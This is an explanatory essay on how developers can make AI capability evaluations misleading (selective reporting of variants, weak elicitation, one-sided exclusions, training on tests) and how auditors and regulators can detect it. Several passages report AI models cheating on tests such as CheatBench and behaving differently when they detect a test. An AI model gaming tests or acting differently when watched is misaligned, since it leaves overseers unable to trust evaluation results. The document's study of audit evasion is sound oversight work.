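A developer usually has several candidate versions of a model before release. If it tests them all and reports the best score, that score will probably overstate the version's ability, because it is likely to be partly due to luck.

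Suppose all the versions are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two percentage points. (A single version would vary this much in a test of 625 independent attempts if its true success rate were 50 percent.) For independent, normally distributed scores, the best score is on average

expected best score = true rate + c × standard deviation

where c depends only on the number of versions:

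| Versions tested | c | Average gain with a standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |

The lowest score falls below the true rate by the same amount. If ten versions all have a true success rate of 50 percent, the lowest score will average about 47 percent, and the developer can report that the model is below a 50 percent threshold. A single version would score 47 percent or less about 7 percent of the time, but at least one of the ten would do so about half the time.

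These gains apply when chance affects each version's score independently. If all versions attempt the same tasks, their scores are correlated, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every score. A correlation of r multiplies the gain by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Selection can also find a version that really is better. If real differences and chance contribute equally to the variance of the scores, about half the gain is real, provided that the developer releases the version it selected.

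A regulator who sees only the reported score doesn't know how many versions the developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden versions it would take for a published lead to lose statistical support. In its examples, 27 related versions required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely their scores were correlated. Of 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it, 391 lacked statistical support even without any hidden versions. A regulator could similarly calculate how many unreported tests would be enough to explain why a reported score of 47 is three points below a threshold of 50.

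The effect also appears when many companies each submit one honest score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the two leading scores on SWE-bench Verified, both 79.2 percent, were too high by 0.9 points because ranking by score favors lucky results. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement for the leader ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the questions private doesn't remove this overstatement, because it comes from chance. Scores at the bottom of a ranking tend to be too low, so a regulator who exempts the lowest-scoring models from further tests will exempt some that were only unlucky.

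### The private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of testing many versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Users ask a question, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses.

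*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena without having to publish all the results. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard.

To measure the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A company that published only the better score in each pair would have gained several places.

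LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can withhold the lower score benefits from this noise. Publishing only the 1069 would have put the model 8.5 points above the average of its two scores.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent results. A summary box puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. LMArena pointed out that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and calculated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points. If the margins for the identical copies, about 21 points either way, are 95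 percent margins, the best of 27 identical models would gain roughly 20 points. On the usual Elo scale for such scores, a 20-point lead means winning about 53 percent of comparisons, and a 100-point lead means winning 64 percent.

Anonymous testing of unreleased models was not secret, since LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed it and the platform had published such a policy in March 2024. But LMArena had apparently not been explicit that every company may test several variants, because it promised in its reply to the paper to state this explicitly in future. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own rules.

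Llama 4 also raised a more serious problem than lucky scores, because an accurate score for one version gave a false impression of another. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), the platform said that Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. The Decoder reported that the ordinary version did much worse on the same test.

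The platform has since changed some of its rules. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025), LMArena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wanted a score listed before the full release had to confirm in writing that the tested and released models were identical. But Arena's policy in October, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the platform to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time.

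New votes correct the winner's score but don't show how many variants lost. If the old votes stay in the total, adding an equal number of new ones only halves the bias. A regulator can remove this bias by testing the released version again on new tasks and using only those results, but the retest can't show whether the developer kept a more capable version for internal use.

### Weak elicitation

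A developer can get a low score without selecting among versions by giving the model only ten minutes per task and no way to retry after an error. Suppose the model succeeds in 35 percent of attempts under those conditions and in 55 percent with the harness the developer sells to customers. The developer can describe the weaker set-up accurately in its report and still place the model below a 50 percent threshold.

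McCaslin and colleagues warned that reporting results only from models with safeguards switched on can also make the models look less dangerous than they would be if someone got around the safeguards. The follow-up *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that many reports gave basic information about elicitation, but readers might need more detail to tell whether the results came close to what the model could do.

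Developers may have the opposite incentive when they advertise a model's skills. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (September 2026) criticised companies for publishing scores on programming tasks with very little information about the harness, prompts and tools. A regulator could compare the effort a developer put into its advertised scores with the effort it put into its risk tests. If the developer used its best harness for the product announcement and a bare one for the hacking test, it should have to explain why.

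The best check is to let an independent team try to get a higher score with the safeguards off. If the team succeeds, the developer's figure was too low. If it fails, a more skilled team or one with more time might still succeed.

### Dropped runs and one-sided corrections

Some runs fail because a server crashes or a file is missing, and a developer has good reason to exclude them. But the exclusions distort the total if the developer looks for these problems mainly in runs whose results it dislikes. Suppose a model succeeds in 530 of 1,000 runs, and the developer excludes 110 runs because of minor network faults. If 100 of those were successes, the reported success rate falls from 53 percent to 48.3 percent (430 of 890). All the faults may be real, but similar faults may remain among the failures that are still counted.

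Cheating by the model makes such exclusions harder to judge, because the rule can affect a large share of the runs. On CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gray Swan measured a rate of 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5 in its test of similar behaviour, UA.News reported. The tests used different tasks, so both rates could be right, but a developer that drops every run with cheating could get very different totals depending on how it defines cheating.

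Corrections can be one-sided too. Suppose the grading program records 520 successes and 480 failures, and 5 percent of each are wrong. Correcting all 50 errors gives 518 successes, or 51.8 percent. If the developer rechecks only the successes, it removes 26 and reports 494, or 49.4 percent. Each correction is right, but the reported rate is now below 50 percent when the true rate is above it. The follow-up to Anthropic's staff survey had the same weakness, because the company contacted only the people whose answers implied higher risk.

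A rule for invalid runs, written before the test and applied by someone who can't see the scores, prevents much of this. The developer should keep the excluded runs in its list and report the total with and without them. When correcting scores, graders should recheck both successes and failures. In October 2026, Arena replaced rules that had sometimes misjudged whether an agent's commands had failed. It announced the new method in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), so readers could tell that the method might be why a score had changed. Such a notice doesn't show that the new scoring is better, and a lenient standard applied equally to every run can still produce a misleading total.

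### Training on the test

Training a model on a test, or on very similar material, can raise its score more than it improves the skill being tested. A developer that wants a low score can instead train the model to refuse the kinds of requests in the test, while it still answers the same requests when they are reworded.

Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share of this data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The training brought only limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI model, so the result doesn't show how much a company would gain on the live leaderboard. But private testing gives companies more of the questions that users ask on Chatbot Arena.

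A promise not to train on a test is hard to verify. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Epoch AI kept their partnership on FrontierMath secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This does not prove that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders who saw o3's score at first could not have known they had a reason to ask.

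Testing models on new, private questions is the usual defense against gaming. If a model does much better on the old public questions than on equally hard new ones, the developer may have trained on the old ones, deliberately or by accident. But private questions don't guarantee a better measure. In a computer simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), private questions reduced the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test on real markets. Private questions also become less useful each time they are used, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record them.

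### Stopping at a convenient moment

Suppose a model's true success rate is 50 percent and the developer plans 1,000 independent attempts. The measured rate will be 47 percent or lower about 3 percent of the time after all 1,000 attempts, but about 31 percent of the time after the first 100. A developer that looks at the results after 100 attempts can stop if it likes them and continue if it doesn't. A small number of attempts is a warning sign, but the developer can attribute it to a limited budget.

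The developer can also run the risk tests just before further training makes the model better at hacking, or just before its engineers finish a stronger harness.

To prevent early stopping, the regulator can require a fixed number of attempts or a stopping rule that accounts for repeated checks of the results. Arena has such a rule for public models, whose tests it can't pause or end once they have begun, but it lets companies withdraw unreleased models at any time. A fixed number of attempts doesn't solve the problem of timing, because developers keep improving models and harnesses after any test. The regulator therefore also needs a rule for which changes are large enough to require a new test.

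### Deliberate gaming and ordinary bias

Few of these cases prove intent to deceive. The strongest evidence concerns Llama 4. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is close to an admission, though it comes from a former employee rather than the company. The platform said only that Meta had not interpreted the platform's policy as expected, which leaves room for a misunderstanding.

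Testing 27 variants doesn't prove bad intent, because developers need to compare versions before they choose one. Engineers may also search for bugs when a result surprises them but accept an expected result without checking it. This produces one-sided exclusions even if everyone believes they are correcting mistakes. The regulator can correct the total the same way with or without bad intent, but it needs other evidence, such as internal messages, to establish intent.

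Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. The transcripts are then genuine and the scores correct, but they are a poor guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The developer may have done nothing to cause the difference, and complete records of the test would not reveal it.

### Registering the test in advance

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences often register their plans before they collect data, so that readers can tell a prediction from an explanation invented afterwards. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI conferences and journals don't require this. The paper recommends that they do, but notes that researchers in other fields have found registration can cause stress and lengthen projects.

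For a capability test, the plan should name the model version or the rule for choosing it, the tasks, the harness, the time limits and the number of attempts. It should also define an invalid run, explain how graders will score and combine the results, and state which total would count as reaching the threshold. If the developer finds a real fault during the test, it can depart from the plan, but it should report the totals with and without the change. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose whether they registered in advance which results would disprove their conclusions.

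A plan offers little protection if the developer has already tried the test on the same model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses this problem for researchers who use AI models to classify data. These researchers can keep changing the prompt until the model gives the result they want. The paper proposes that they register the full procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried when the plan was made.

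Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written a set of peer reviews from 2020, before such models were widely available, so the true share was presumably zero. In the other, models compared what people had eaten on two consecutive days, chosen so that neither day tended to be lower in calories. The researchers tried 11 set-ups on 20 models from four companies. A set-up that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next model in 73.9 percent of cases for the reviews and 72.7 percent for the diets.

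They then followed their own procedure, registering the experiment in March 2026 and testing the first suitable model released afterwards, Grok 4.20. Of the seven set-ups that had produced false results on the previous model, six failed on the new one. Seven cases are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, since even a true rate of 45 percent would be compatible with this result.

About a quarter of the false results in the larger experiment survived the change of model. The protection was also weaker when the next model had to come from the same company, though it still stopped at least half of the false results. That condition is closer to an AI developer's situation, since a developer registers a test for its own next model. Unlike the researchers, the developer also has the advantage of being able to train that model knowing the plan. A regulator could reduce this advantage by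 registering the type and difficulty of the tasks but keeping the tasks themselves secret until the developer has committed to the model's weights.

### Logging every run

A plan also can't show how many tests the developer ran before registering it. To count them, the regulator needs a log of every run, including abandoned ones. The testing software could give each run a number when it starts, and record the time, the test, the settings and the fingerprint of the model. If the developer sends the regulator a fingerprint of the log every day, the regulator can detect whether a run is later removed.

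Suppose the report contains one series of tests with a score of 47 percent, but the log shows ten series on ten versions, with an average score of 50 percent. The regulator can then ask for the other nine series and find out why the developer chose this one. A regulator with a complete log could also count the hidden versions, a number that Yang and Chen had to treat as unknown.

Regulators would still have to interpret the count. Developers test models automatically many times during training, and most of those tests are not meant for a risk report. Without a registered plan, the regulator would have a list of every run but no agreed rule for which ones should have counted. A strict reporting duty might also discourage developers from running exploratory tests, because any alarming result would be on record. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating alarming exploratory results as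 a reason to ask further questions rather than as an automatic breach of a threshold.

The log covers only runs that go through the logging software. A developer could copy a model to a contractor's computers and test it there first. Records of computing use and payments to contractors might reveal a large test, but a test of a few hundred short questions uses so little computing power that it could easily go unnoticed.

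## What theory says about auditing a developer that adapts

A developer that knows how a regulator will check it can prepare for the check. Researchers have used simplified models to work out how effective such preparation can be and how an auditor can counter it. They proved most of their results for fairness audits of classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into two groups, such as loan applications to accept or reject. In a typical audit, the auditor submits applications from men and women and compares the acceptance rates.

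A capability test has a similar structure, because each attempt succeeds or fails and the regulator calculates a rate. Proofs that use only this structure apply to capability tests without changes. Other proofs assume that a model always answers the same question in the same way, or that the auditor already knows some of the right answers, and those assumptions are often false for AI agents.

### When the developer controls the only source

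Suppose a lender accepts 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. A common American rule of thumb requires

acceptance rate of women / acceptance rate of men ≥ 0.8

The lender's ratio is 0.5. But if the auditor sees only the answers the lender sends through a special audit connection, the lender can change 18 of the women's rejections to acceptances there. The ratio rises to 48/60, or 0.8, so the lender passes while its real customers still get the old decisions.

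Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, proved that an auditor with no other source of information can't detect this. The lender knows the questions and the rule, so it can send a set of answers that passes. Any useful audit has at least one such set, because otherwise even a fair lender would fail. The auditor then receives exactly what a fair lender might have sent, so no analysis of the answers can tell the two lenders apart. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the lender can adjust those answers too.

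This argument applies beyond fairness, and it is even stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a developer can make any model fail. If its real model succeeds in 53 percent of hacking attempts, it can connect the regulator to a weakened version that succeeds in 47 percent. A developer that wants a high score has less freedom, because it can't send correct answers it can't find.

The remedy is a second source that the developer doesn't control, such as the product that ordinary users see. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between the data TikTok supplied through its official research connection and what its public site showed. The second source can be imperfect, as long as the auditor knows how often the two sources disagree when the developer is honest. If e is that rate and the developer has changed a share γ of its answers, the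 expected rate of disagreement is

r = γ × (1 − e) + (1 − γ) × e

The first term covers changed answers that the comparison detects, and the second covers unchanged answers that it mistakenly marks as different. Suppose the auditor compares 100 pairs of answers and e is 10 percent. An honest developer will produce 16 or more disagreements only about 4 percent of the time, so the auditor can treat that many as a sign of manipulation. If the developer changed 20 percent of its answers, r is 26 percent and the auditor will catch it about 99 percent of the time. If it changed 5 percent, r is 14 percent and the auditor will catch it only about a third of the time.

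Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such an audit of a program that predicts people's incomes. Their second source lacked people's gender, so they guessed it from first names with 94.2 percent accuracy. They reported that 127 comparisons detected the manipulation 70 percent of the time when the company had changed 32 percent of the negative answers for women. Their formula gives nearly 100 percent for the same inputs, so the 70 percent figure is hard to interpret.

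They also proved that the check fails if the audited developer supplies the value of e. In the example above, a developer that had changed 20 percent of its answers could claim that 26 percent of pairs differ for innocent reasons. An auditor who believed this would expect 26 disagreements, find about 26, and miss the changed answers.

This remedy is harder to use on AI models, because their answers vary. If a model solves a task half the time, its results will differ in half of all pairs of attempts. With e at 50 percent, the formula gives 50 percent whatever γ is, so the regulator learns nothing from comparing single answers and has to compare success rates instead. The public product also has its safeguards on, so it isn't a good comparison for a test with the safeguards off, and a model that a company uses only internally has no public version. The developer must also not recognise the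 regulator among its users, and an account that makes hundreds of hacking attempts would be easy to notice.

### A model that changes after the audit

A developer can also answer every question honestly and then switch to a model that gives the same answers to those questions but behaves differently on others. An audit is manipulation-proof if such a switch could change the audited figure only slightly.

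To measure this, researchers consider every model that the developer might use and that agrees with all the recorded answers. The diameter of this set is the largest difference in the audited figure between any two of its members:

diameter = highest figure in the set − lowest figure in the set

Suppose a lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and the audited figure is the men's acceptance rate minus the women's. The auditor asks about ten men and ten women, and the lender accepts five of each. If the lender's model can give any combination of answers, a replacement could keep those 20 answers but accept the other 90 men and reject the other 90 women, for a gap of +0.9. It could also do the opposite, for a gap of −0.9. The diameter is the difference between these two gaps, 1.8.

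Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved the general formula for such fully flexible models. If the auditor asks about a share s of each group,

diameter = 2 × (1 − s)

The formula depends only on how many people from each group the auditor asks about, so choosing questions strategically works no better than choosing them at random. To get the diameter below 0.1, the auditor would have to ask about more than 95 percent of both groups.

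The auditor can do much better when the model is simple. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender accepts everyone above some income and rejects everyone below it. Ten well-chosen questions are enough to find the cutoff among 1,000 applicants with different incomes, because each answer halves the remaining possibilities. After that, any replacement model of the same type that matches those ten answers must make the same decision as the original for each of the 1,000 applicants.

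Godinot and colleagues tested four types of classifier, from simple linear models to large collections of decision trees, on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes. The auditor could query a tenth of each dataset. The more easily a type of model could fit random labels, the more room it left for manipulation. The versions that predicted best were mostly easy to audit, but a developer could usually switch to the hardest version to audit and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

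For a single success rate, the same reasoning gives a diameter of 1 − s. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 200 of 10,000 possible hacking tasks, and the model solves 47 percent of those 200. A fully flexible replacement could give the same results on those 200 tasks and still have an overall success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. The ordinary sampling formulas don't cover this case because they assume that the model stays the same. A commitment to the model's weights, checked again on the machines that serve users, prevents the replacement, so the formulas apply again.

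The theory makes two assumptions that help the auditor, but neither can be relied on for large language models. The first is that the auditor knows which class of models the developer uses. Knowing that a model is a large neural network rules out very little, because further training or a filter can change its answers to selected prompts. The second is that the developer will repeat any answer it has already given, so the auditor can detect a replaced model by asking the same questions again. Language models often give a different answer the second time even when they haven't been replaced. A regulator who allows for this must treat even more models as compatible with the recorded answers.

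### Records chosen to look representative

A developer that publishes only some of its records can choose which ones. Suppose 530 of 1,000 test runs succeeded, and the developer publishes 100 runs, of which only 47 succeeded. If it picks extra failures without considering their other features, the published runs may be unusually short or come mostly from the hardest tasks, and a reader who knows the usual mix could notice. A more careful developer would pick 100 runs that contain 47 successes and also match the full 1,000 in length, difficulty and the tools the model used.

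Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, studied how well a detector could recognise such a selection. In their model, someone flips a coin and shows the detector either an honest random sample or a selected one, and the detector guesses which it is. The detector's advantage is the difference between its chance of guessing correctly and the 50 percent it would get by chance. For records that differ along one normally distributed measurement, the bound has the form

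advantage ≤ K × W / C + a remainder that shrinks as K grows

K is the number of published records, and C is a constant that depends on how spread out the data are. W is the Wasserstein distance between an honest sample and a selected one, which measures how much the records in one would have to change to match the other. The developer selects records to make W as small as possible. If the right-hand side is 0.02, the detector will be right at most 52 percent of the time, even if it has the true distribution of the records. The bound covers only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare distributions, so another test might do better. But in experiments on artificial data and on real data about defendants and incomes, Fukuchi and colleagues found selections that looked both fair and representative.

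Small shifts are the easiest to hide. In the hacking example, even an honest draw of 100 runs would contain 47 or fewer successes about one time in eight. To get from 90 successes to 47, the developer would have to change the mix of runs much more and would find it harder to keep everything else looking normal.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers report total results as well as sample transcripts, so choosing which transcripts to submit doesn't change the reported success rate, but it can affect how readers interpret that rate. A developer could include failures where the model gave up at once and leave out those where it nearly succeeded. The chosen transcripts could still match the full list in every property the AI Office checks, so the Office has to draw the random sample itself.

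### Check questions hidden among the others

An auditor can also make it harder for the developer to tailor its answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* describes a case where tailoring was easy. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta monitored the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, which gave a false impression of compliance.

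In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) first calculated how few answers a company has to change to hide unfairness when it knows the audit questions. Changing one answer in a group of 200 moves that group's acceptance rate by half a percentage point. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, a company can therefore hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers.

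The auditor can plant check questions for which it already knows the company's true answer, for example from the public product. The chance of catching at least one changed answer is

P = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Here n is the number of questions in the audit, m is the number of answers the company changes, and k is the number of check questions. The value q is the chance that the company can't tell a check question from an ordinary one. If it recognises a check question, it answers honestly and the check is wasted.

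Suppose a model succeeds in 530 of 1,000 hacking attempts and the developer wants to report less than 50 percent. It has to change 31 successes to failures. The chance of catching it is then:

| Check questions (k) | q = 0.8 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 6% |
| 50 | 72% | 27% |
| 120 | 95% | 53% |

Disguising check questions well therefore helps more than using many of them. Fifty questions with q at 0.8 work better than 120 with q at 0.2.

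The protocol in the paper forces the company to change more answers. It has four steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The company answers all of them and commits to the answers.
3. The auditor picks some of the questions at random, adds the check questions, and retrieves only those answers. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method in which the company's computer processes an encrypted request against the whole database without learning which entry the auditor wanted.
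4. The auditor calculates the result and compares the check answers with the known ones.

The company can't adjust only the answers that the auditor will see, so it has to make the whole candidate set look acceptable. It also needs a margin, because a random selection may look worse than the set as a whole. For the fairness gap, the number of changes that is enough to pass with probability 1 − δ is

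m = (d − ε + √(2 × ln(4/δ)/n′)) × N′

Here d is the true gap in the candidate set and ε is the permitted gap. N′ and n′ are the sizes of the smaller group in the candidate set and in the auditor's selection. With 2,000 candidates, 400 selected questions, equal groups and a true gap one point above the limit, 220 changes are enough for the company to pass 95 percent of the time. This example requires a permitted gap of at least 21 points, because the company can't reduce the gap below zero. With five check questions and q at 0.8, the chance of detection rises from 2 percent in the ordinary audit to 37 percent.

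But fewer than 220 changes might be enough, so the real improvement may be smaller. To bring the gap just down to the limit, the company needs ten changes among the 2,000 answers. That is the same share as two in 400, and the chance of detection stays at 2 percent, but the company would pass only about half the time. Most of the protocol's benefit therefore comes from the margin a company needs to be confident of passing.

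In the paper's experiments with 50 check questions, hiding the selection raised the chance of detection from 68 to 90 percent on data about defendants of different races, but only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent on a hate speech dataset with one very small group. These comparisons have a related weakness. The figures for the ordinary audit assume that the company hides half of its unfairness, while those for the new protocol match a company that removes all of it. Removing all of it requires changing about twice the share of answers, which accounts for most of the difference in detection.

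Godinot and colleagues expected the method to work for other measures, provided that the auditor knows how much one changed answer can change the result. In a capability test, one answer changes the success rate by 1/n. Suppose the developer in the hacking example must run 5,000 attempts, of which the regulator secretly selects 1,000. To be 95 percent sure of staying below the threshold, the developer would have to change about 270 scores, or 5.4 percent instead of 3.1 percent. With 50 check questions and q at 0.8, the chance of detection would rise from 72 to about 89 percent.

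This would take the developer five times as much computing power, which matters far more for an AI agent that works for hours than for a classifier. Good check questions are also harder to find. The regulator needs tasks it knows the model can solve almost every time, such as those an earlier, weaker model solved reliably. The developer might guess that these tasks are the check questions and avoid altering their scores.

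### Effort goes where the regulator looks

Even a developer that never falsifies an answer can respond to an audit by fixing the problems the regulator is most likely to notice. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before choosing its own.

In their model, the auditor receives a statistic for each kind of harm, such as the failure rate in one category of safety tests. A trusted service adds random noise to the statistics to protect the people in the data. The auditor decides how much of its capacity for follow-up investigations to give each statistic, and how precise each one should be. Multiplying the share of follow-up by a score for precision gives η, which measures how closely the auditor watches that harm. The developer then chooses its efforts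 m₁, m₂ and so on to minimise

η₁ × g₁(m₁) + η₂ × g₂(m₂) + … + cost of the efforts

where g₁ and g₂ are the amounts of each harm that remain after the developer's efforts. The developer cares about harm only to the extent that the auditor watches it.

Suppose a model has two kinds of harm, each starting at 10 units. An effort of m reduces a harm to 10 × e^(−m) and costs m²/2, and the developer can spend at most 1 in total. If it puts equal effort into both, each falls to about 3.7, for a total of 7.4. If the auditor watches the first harm with η at 0.6 and the second with η at 0.12, the developer shifts effort to the first. The harms then fall to 2.7 and 5.8, for a total of 8.5. More harm remains for the same spending because effort has diminishing returns.

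Burnat and Davidson proved that this shift increases the weighted harm that remains in a symmetric case like this one, when the less visible harm is at least as important as the more visible one. They weighted each harm by its importance and by how poorly the auditor can see it. The shift can help in other cases. In their example, the first of three harms is three times as important as each of the others. Moving most of the auditor's attention to it lowered the weighted harm from 4.19 to 3.97, although the other two harms grew.

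The numbers in such examples depend on invented costs, and nobody has tested whether real developers respond this way. The model also leaves out other reasons to reduce harm, such as reputation, lawsuits and the developer's own concern. But the same incentive exists without privacy noise if a developer knows that the regulator watches some risks less closely, perhaps because it has few experts on them or because the evidence is secret. If a regulator tests hacking thoroughly and manipulation of users hardly at all, a fall in the hacking score may partly reflect effort the developer has moved away from reducing manipulation. To notice this, the regulator has to keep measuring the risks it considers less important.

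### Rules that make compliance the best choice

A regulator can try to design a rule that makes non-compliant developers prefer to stay out of the market, instead of trying to catch every violation. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026), a developer pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which determines how much it may earn depending on how its model performs on test data. The regulator wants a set of licences from which no non-compliant developer can expect to earn more than the fee, but every compliant developer can if it chooses the right one.

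The paper proves that such a set of licences exists exactly when the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. (Closed means that the set includes its boundary.) Convex means that a mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant:

if P and Q are non-compliant, so is λ × P + (1 − λ) × Q, for every λ between 0 and 1

P and Q are the probabilities of each test result for two models, and λ is the share of requests the developer sends to the first.

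A limit on one average satisfies this condition, but a list of several limits usually doesn't. If two models have harm rates of 2 and 3 percent and the limit is 1 percent, every mixture of them also exceeds the limit. But suppose a developer must stay below 50 percent on both a hacking test and a biology test. Model A scores 60 percent on hacking and 20 percent on biology, and model B scores 20 and 60, so each exceeds one limit. A service that sends half of its requests to each model scores 40 percent on both tests and passes.

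No set of licences can attract the mixture, which meets both limits, while keeping out models A and B, which fail. Under any licence, the mixture's expected earnings are the average of what A and B would earn. If the fee is 15 and neither A nor B would earn more than 15 under any licence, the mixture wouldn't either, so its developer would stay out.

Singh and colleagues suggested two solutions. The regulator can also ban every mixture of non-compliant models, which excludes some developers that meet the limits, or it can replace the list with a single measure, such as a weighted average of the scores. Neither works well for dangerous capabilities. A low biology score shouldn't offset a high hacking score, and an attacker who can retry will eventually reach model A. For such risks, the regulator has reason to test each model behind a service separately and to ban the mixture, even if the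 rule no longer meets the paper's definition of a perfect outcome.

The theorem also assumes that developers know how their models will perform, care about expected earnings, and can't falsify the test results. A licence therefore doesn't solve the problem of developers controlling the audit connection.

Rare harms are also hard to detect with a single test. Suppose one model causes a certain harm once in a million uses and another once in 10,000. If a licence pays at most 250 and the payment depends on one test, the two models' expected earnings differ by at most 0.025, so the developer of the worse model has almost no reason to decline the licence. After 10,000 tests, the worse model has a 63 percent chance of having caused the harm at least once, compared with 1 percent for the better one, so a licence that depends on all those tests could clearly separate the two.

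## Who does the checking, with what access and what penalties

The theoretical results above mostly assume an auditor who wants to find errors and reports every one. Real auditors may work for the developer, see only what it chooses to show them, or lose a contract if they report bad news.

Suppose three honest, competent people review the same 1,000 transcripts from the invented hacking test, in which the developer reported a success rate of 47 percent after setting 40 tasks aside. A company engineer and an outside auditor both confirm every score, but the engineer reports to the manager who wants to release the model, and the auditor has no right to ask whether there were other tasks. Only the third reviewer, a government inspector who can read the usage logs, finds the 200 missing attempts and recalculates the rate as 50 percent.

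### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how far readers can rely on an audit. At higher levels, auditors have more access, spend longer on the audit and take fewer of the company's statements on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
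| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, safety documents, interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models and their weights, detailed logs, relevant internal messages, any system or decision | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

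In the hacking example, an AAL-1 auditor would run its own tasks and might find that the model is more capable than the developer reported, but it would still take the developer's account of the original test largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests and read samples of the logs, so it could find the 40 missing tasks if the samples included them. An AAL-3 auditor could search all the logs, and an AAL-4 auditor could also detect if the developer had falsified them.

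Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports combine features of the two lowest levels, since METR read unredacted documents but had to accept many claims without verifying them.

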